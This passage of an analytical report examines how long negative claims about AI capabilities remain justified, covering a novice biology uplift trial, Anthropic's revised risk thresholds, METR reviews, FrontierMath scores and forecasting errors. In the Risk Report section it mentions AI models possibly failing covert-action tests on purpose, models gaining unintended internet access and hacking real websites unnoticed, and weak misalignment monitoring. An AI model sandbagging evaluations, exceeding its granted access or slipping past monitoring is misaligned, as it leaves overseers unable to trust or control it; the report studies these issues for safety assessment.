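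METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the report. This included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The absence of such reports is fairly good evidence, given how many people were using the model. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Its agreement also didn't extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

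Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, though it removed nothing from the text. METR said it wanted future agreements to let a company redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

### A trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, what people can do with a model's help matters more than what the model knows. Models now beat experts on many written tests of biology, but those tests don't measure whether a beginner with a chatbot could carry out the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this so far.

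The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together represented a more worrying project. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

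Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the experiment by how many people completed all three core tasks. The table compares the results with what the team assumed when it chose the number of participants, and with what a panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted.

| Completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by the panel | 27.0% | 12.0% |
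| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. At the upper end, about 17 people in 100 would succeed instead of about 7.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also used a statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They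 chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

### No significant effect, or evidence of no effect?

Hong and colleagues say the trial was too small given the success rates it observed. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, rising to 73% if AI had tripled the odds.

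Suppose someone thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it made no difference, and then learned only that the trial found no significant effect. A trial with 36% power misses a doubling 64% of the time. When there is no effect, it correctly finds none about 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.64 divided by 0.95, or 0.67, so the probability of a doubling falls from 50% to about 40%. By the same calculation, the probability of a tripling falls from 50% to about 22%. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, because the AI group did slightly worse, but they don't come close to ruling it out.

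To support a claim that AI makes no important difference, researchers have to say how large a difference would be important, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. By that standard, the trial is good evidence against a fivefold increase in the success rate of beginners like its participants, but weak evidence against a doubling. With a 6.6% success rate in the internet group, a trial would need roughly 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

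The result is also narrow in scope. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make real misuse harder. But many of them probably got less out of the models than a determined person would. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one chatbot. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. By the time they published it in February 2026, Anthropic had also released a newer model, Opus 4.6.

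Two studies from early 2024 had also found no significant effect, though neither tested laboratory work. The research organisation RAND had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave 100 biology experts and students written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. For accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

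The RAND and OpenAI studies were both reasonable for the models of the time. RAND's researchers concluded that planning a biological attack was then beyond what language models could help with, a much stronger claim than their finding of no significant difference between a few teams. OpenAI was more careful and described the benefit as mild at most. Within a year and a half, OpenAI was treating one of its products as possibly dangerous in biology. This doesn't show that the 2024 results were wrong, because the models had changed, but anyone who had taken them to mean that chatbots don't help with biological attacks would have been unprepared.

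Researchers also disagree about why beginners fail. A common view is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and can't easily get from text. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea and may create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian extremist who successfully carried out complex chemical work for a bomb.

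The novice trial partly supports both sides. Hardly anyone finished all the core tasks, even with AI. But experts had expected one of those tasks to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, and over half of the internet group completed it without a teacher. One of the tasks that most people failed required them to choose the right materials, and the chatbots often gave wrong answers about this. A better model could remove that barrier, but it might not make up for a lack of manual skill.

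### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds

On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. The first version, from 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a given capability, Anthropic would apply specified safeguards, and if it couldn't apply them, it would not train or deploy the model.

The tests had already proved hard to specify. In October 2024 the second version replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. It also dropped a rule that testing should leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in computing, because nobody could measure such a margin with confidence. Anthropic's public record of these changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques,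 such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered, though the company thought the omission was unlikely to have mattered much.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the third version. The first was that thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous when more powerful models arrived. It had applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty about the risk did little to persuade governments or competitors to act.

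The other reasons were political and practical. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI development moved.

The third version still has capability thresholds. For each one, it lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the industry recommendations are to make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, rather than to adopt particular safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to get an outside review in some circumstances.

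Only the first of the three reasons is about evidence, and the case of Opus 4.6 supports it, since most of the tests for that model were no longer informative. But doubt about whether a model is dangerous isn't a reason to relax the required response. Under the old rule, doubt led to stronger safeguards. The other two reasons concern what Anthropic would lose by acting alone. In terms of the C/(C+L) rule, the company was saying that C would be far higher for future safeguards than for the filters on Opus 4. That may be true, and it would justify accepting a higher probability of danger, but better testing would not settle an argument about costs and competition.

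### Changing the wording of a threshold

A model can also end up below a capability threshold because its developer moved the threshold. The tests of Opus 4.6 include a small example. In one trial, biologists used the model to write a difficult laboratory plan, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures the plan contained. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 would be an important sign of increasing capability. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, reasoning that even a few critical failures would stop someone from carrying out the plan.

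The change didn't affect the verdict, because the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, but it would matter for a later model whose users averaged three. The group using the previous model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 failures but had four days for the task instead of three, so the trial can't show whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful.

The thresholds in the policy have changed too. The Risk Report of August 2026 used definitions that Anthropic had revised in May and July and set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One threshold concerns new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In 2025 the corresponding threshold was whether a model could substantially help a moderately well-funded state programme. A model now crosses the threshold if it can stand in for scarce human experts, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could do what would otherwise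 require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

This version is easier to test because it specifies who would use the model and what they would otherwise lack, but it also covers less. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that replacing a rare expert was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. A model that made ordinary teams much faster without replacing any specialist might not meet the threshold and still be dangerous.

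The threshold for automated research changed even more. Until February 2026, a model crossed it if it could do the work of one entry-level researcher. Now a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July, Anthropic added that the second condition requires the overall rate of progress to actually double. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate this year, but AI tools doubled it back to normal, the model would not meet this condition.

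Anthropic defends this by saying that the threshold is meant to identify when AI progress starts to become self-reinforcing, and that a steady trend is a reason to expect the trend to continue. But the tools in the example would still be very powerful, and progress would jump if whatever had been slowing it down went away. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

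Mowshowitz found the new research threshold harder to understand but acceptable. He objected mainly to changing the rules at all. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading developer will change the threshold or find another way around it. He would like companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a product easily talk themselves into exceptions. He also thinks that developers would respond to a model that was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far.

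Both sides have a point, since a badly worded threshold can miss the danger it was meant to catch. But "below the threshold" may not mean the same thing in one report as it did in the last, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them. Anthropic publishes every version of its policy with a list of changes, so readers can at least check what changed. A developer could make comparison easier still by judging each new model against both the old wording and the new.

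### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the reworded threshold for new weapons. It already treats this model and several others as able to significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, a capability it couldn't rule out for Opus 4.

Outside reviewers who read the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed the new line, but they thought the investigation was thin. The conclusion depended mostly on the opinions of experts who had tried to get useful help from the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. As far as the reviewers could tell, no independent organisation had tested the model for these dangers before its release, although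 Anthropic had given outsiders early access to test for other risks.

The reviewers also suspected under-elicitation in one automated test, a biology design task. Human participants spent two to three hours on it, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and an inference budget of one million tokens (about $50). The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget or show how the score changed as the budget grew. The request was reasonable, because models solved many more problems in advanced mathematics when testers raised their budget from one million tokens to ten million.

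The August Risk Report also covered the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own while doing important work inside Anthropic. The company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate for automated research at "low", but the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this estimate than before, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

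Anthropic's argument about misalignment starts from the claim that current models probably can't plan or act covertly to any great extent. Models did badly on tests of hiding their reasoning and disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true but pointed out that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise the tests and fail them on purpose. Anthropic acknowledged that if this claim were false, many of its other claims would fail too.

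Another part of the argument was that the company would probably notice if a model misbehaved. Mowshowitz replied that models in one of its evaluations had had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and had hacked real websites in three incidents, and that this was found only in a later review. When monitoring has already missed a problem that large, a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

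METR examined the misalignment estimate in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

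## How long does a negative claim stay justified?

A negative claim about AI needs a date because the evidence for it comes from the models and methods of a particular time. When METR agreed in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models had been low, for example, it meant as of July. New models can make a claim outdated even if it was right, as they had with the novice biology trial by the time its results came out. People also find better ways to use old models.

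Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, keeps a list of unsolved mathematical problems for testing models. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of them. Epoch then tried the problem on other models in its own scaffold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and the standard GPT-5.4 all solved it at least some of the time. Opus 4.6 hadn't changed, so anyone who had said a week earlier that it couldn't solve the problem would have been wrong.

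A model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests.

### "Cannot", "cannot yet" and "will not by 2030"

"This model cannot do it" is a claim about one fixed system, so supporting it requires thorough elicitation of that system. Later model releases don't affect the claim, but better elicitation methods can.

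The claim that "models cannot do it yet" requires tests of the best models from every developer, and it may stop being true on the day of the next release. Outsiders can't test models that companies keep to themselves, so they should usually limit the claim to public ones. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) made the limits of their test clear in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per conjecture to prove or disprove 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). This result is little evidence of what a budget of $30,000 would achieve, and even weaker evidence of what next year's models could do.

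"Models will not do it by 2030" is a forecast, and failed tests alone can't support it. When a model fails every problem in a set, success could be one release away or twenty years away. The forecaster also needs evidence about how far models are from succeeding and how fast they are improving.

### FrontierMath, from 2% to 94%

Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with hundreds of unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that a typical problem would take a specialist hours or days, and that none of six leading models solved more than 2%. The models had ample time to think and could write and run code, so under-elicitation wasn't an obvious explanation for the low scores.

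Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at some of the benchmark's hardest problems. Gowers had "no idea how to solve" the ones he saw. Tao called them "extremely challenging" and expected them to resist AI for at least several years. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes the recollections of someone who later wrote problems for the benchmark, describes a feeling at the launch that the benchmark would be safe for years and that machines wouldn't score above 5%.

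Mathematicians whom Epoch AI interviewed around that time agreed that machines could in principle automate their research, but disagreed about when. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake people in about ten years. He discounted claims that AI would never do certain things because it doesn't really understand, since strong chess players had once told him the same about chess computers.

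Six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Scientific American reports that by April 2025 the smaller o4-mini could solve around 20% in Epoch's tests. Epoch then added a fourth tier of 50 problems, designed by professors and postdocs as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch as saying that some might remain unsolved by AI "for decades". The system described in that paper had solved 23 of 48 by May 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the fourth tier, and by then the best score on FrontierMath's main set was 94%.

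The launch results were accurate for the models of November 2024, and the mathematicians were right that the problems were very hard for people. But the time a problem takes a person turned out to be a poor guide to how many years would pass before machines could solve it.

A year after the launch, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) made a negative claim with a much clearer scope. It estimated how many problems models could solve at least once if they kept trying. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The gain from each doubling of runs shrank from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5, which suggested a ceiling just below 50%. Counting every problem that any model solved in any run raised the share to 57%, and Epoch guessed that this would level off below 70%.

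As a check, Epoch picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. It solved none of them. That makes 132 failures per problem, but a low success rate is still possible. If a problem takes ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it will succeed on average once in 1,024 tries, and will fail 132 times in a row 88% of the time.

Epoch didn't treat this ceiling as a limit on future models, and the same article projected that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026.

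The estimate also assumed that few problems had errors. Epoch's reviewers had found errors in about one problem in 20 in 2024, and the 2025 estimate allowed for one in ten. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that a new version had addressed errors in 42% of problems. In the main set, Epoch corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems, leaving 57% unchanged. Models had also solved 57% of problems at least once by October 2025. The match may be a coincidence, and some of the errors may not have affected scores, but a faulty answer key could explain part of the apparent ceiling. Because of the revision, the 2% and the 94% also don't come from quite the same test.

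OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of it, so its models may have seen the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* provides some evidence against this. On the fourth tier, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those that Epoch had withheld. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a model that had seen the answers should have done better on the problems OpenAI had.

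### How well did forecasters do?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

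| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers' median: AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them in September 2026 |

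Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers.

Todd did the scoring informally, choosing the questions and grading his own predictions, some of which were informal remarks and others, by his account, rushed. The questions are also few and closely related. One unexpectedly good generation of models raises both scores and revenue, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to many independent ones. Forecasters didn't underestimate everything, since most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

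Epoch AI describes a survey in which a different group, of 421 people, forecast AI benchmark results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly the best score of 40.7%. They forecast 88% on a software engineering benchmark, where the result was 81%, and 62% on a hacking benchmark, where it was 82%. Most had some AI experience, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A group like that would probably have forecast badly in a period of slow progress.

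Todd gives two reasons for his errors. His forecasts were about halfway between the long-run trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. He had also misjudged low scores. On the curve these benchmarks tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A claim that models "cannot yet" do a task may therefore not last long if the score rose from 2% to 4% in a few months, even though 4% may look like failure.

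Optimists have been wrong too, and not only in Simon's day. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, had AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five forecasts it had settled by August. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so it can't provide an error rate for optimists, just as Clarke's collection couldn't provide one for sceptics.

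### How long until a task is within reach?

METR tracks progress with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. In its latest official estimate, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since the record began in 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023.

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours, and someone claims that AI can't do a job that takes an expert 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The horizon has to double four times, to 24, 48, 96 and then 192 hours. How long the claim lasts depends on whether the trend holds:

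| Pace of progress | Time for four doublings |
|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 131 days | 17 months |
| Every doubling takes 197 days | 26 months |
| The first takes 131 days, and each later one takes 50% longer than the last | 35 months |
| The first takes 131 days, and each later one takes 20% less | 13 months |
| Progress stops after three doublings | Never |

At the end of that time, the model would succeed on half its attempts. If the job is dangerous and someone misusing the model can keep trying, the negative claim stops being safe to rely on well before then. Someone who needs the job done right nearly every time has to wait longer.

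A negative claim may also have less time left than it seems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements can come some time after a model's release. If the latest measurement is four months old, nearly one of the four doublings may already have happened. The measurements are also least certain for the best models. According to METR, most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and even the enlarged set has few tasks that the newest models fail.

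### The sceptic's objection to trend lines

An exponential trend can't continue forever, and it may show no sign that it is about to level off. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo, who aren't sceptical of rapid AI progress, expect growth in computing and in the research workforce to slow, which would slow progress unless AI's own contribution to research made up for it. The trend is also measured on METR's tasks, which are mainly software and research problems with clear scoring, whereas people who pay for five weeks of an expert's time often can't say exactly what counts as success. A model might therefore still be far from able to do such work after four doublings on this measure.

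These are good reasons not to promise that AI will do the job in 17 months. Whether they justify saying that it *won't* depends on the deadline. The claim holds for one year if the doublings take more than 91 days each on average, so it is safe unless progress speeds up considerably. For two years, they have to average more than 182 days. That is 40% longer than the recent figure but shorter than the average since 2019, so the sceptic would be right if progress returned to that long-run average. For four years, they would have to average more than 365 days, nearly three times the recent figure. A sceptic who makes that claim needs a specific reason to expect such a large slowdown, or to think that the measure doesn't apply to the job.

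### When to test again

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements in tools and further training. The tests were supposed to be easier than the dangerous task, by a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold growth that triggered new tests, a model that only just failed one round should still have been below the dangerous level at the next. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the margin.

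Even a correctly measured sixfold margin could have been too small. Better elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as using up to twenty times the training compute, so one good scaffold could have eliminated the margin without any new training.

METR's trend gives another way to size a margin. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.6-fold in six. If the danger begins with tasks that take an expert 40 hours, a developer that tests every six months would need a warning test with tasks that take about 15 hours, or less to allow for sudden jumps. Such jumps are common. For example, the record on FrontierMath's fourth tier rose from 48% in May 2026 to 98% in September, although Epoch corrected errors in the problems in between.

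Some events call for a new test immediately, whatever the schedule. One is another model succeeding at the same task, which led Epoch to try its unsolved problem on older models. Another is finding errors in the original test.

Test questions become less informative as their answers leak into training data, so the First Proof project uses new research problems in each round. First Proof (2026) reports that in October the best system solved nine out of ten, two more than in the previous batch, while its cost fell from $3,200 to $1,888. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Tao had thought unassisted research by AI very unlikely this soon, though people still chose these problems, which is part of research. An entry built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. So in October the claim that AI couldn't prove such results was false, but the evidence still supported the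 narrower claim that downloadable models couldn't. The next batch, in January 2027, will show whether that has changed.

### Weaknesses that remain

Retesting doesn't always overturn a negative claim. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%.

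Occasional slips can produce a drop that large. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will answer correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time. Such a model is excellent for someone who asks one question and can check the answer, but much less suitable for processing thousands of records unattended.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with vision than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks. But other new tests also found problems with vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people, found consistent weaknesses. In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, the most common type of error was misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing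 the picture.

These tests all appeared within about four months, so they show that the weakness is common among current models, but not that the next generation will share it. They are also much stronger evidence that models don't do this reliably than that they cannot do it. The weaker claim is still useful to the historian, because transcribing the photographs of the parish register requires this skill. Even if a new model transcribes the first page perfectly, the historian would still need to check the surnames on the other pages.
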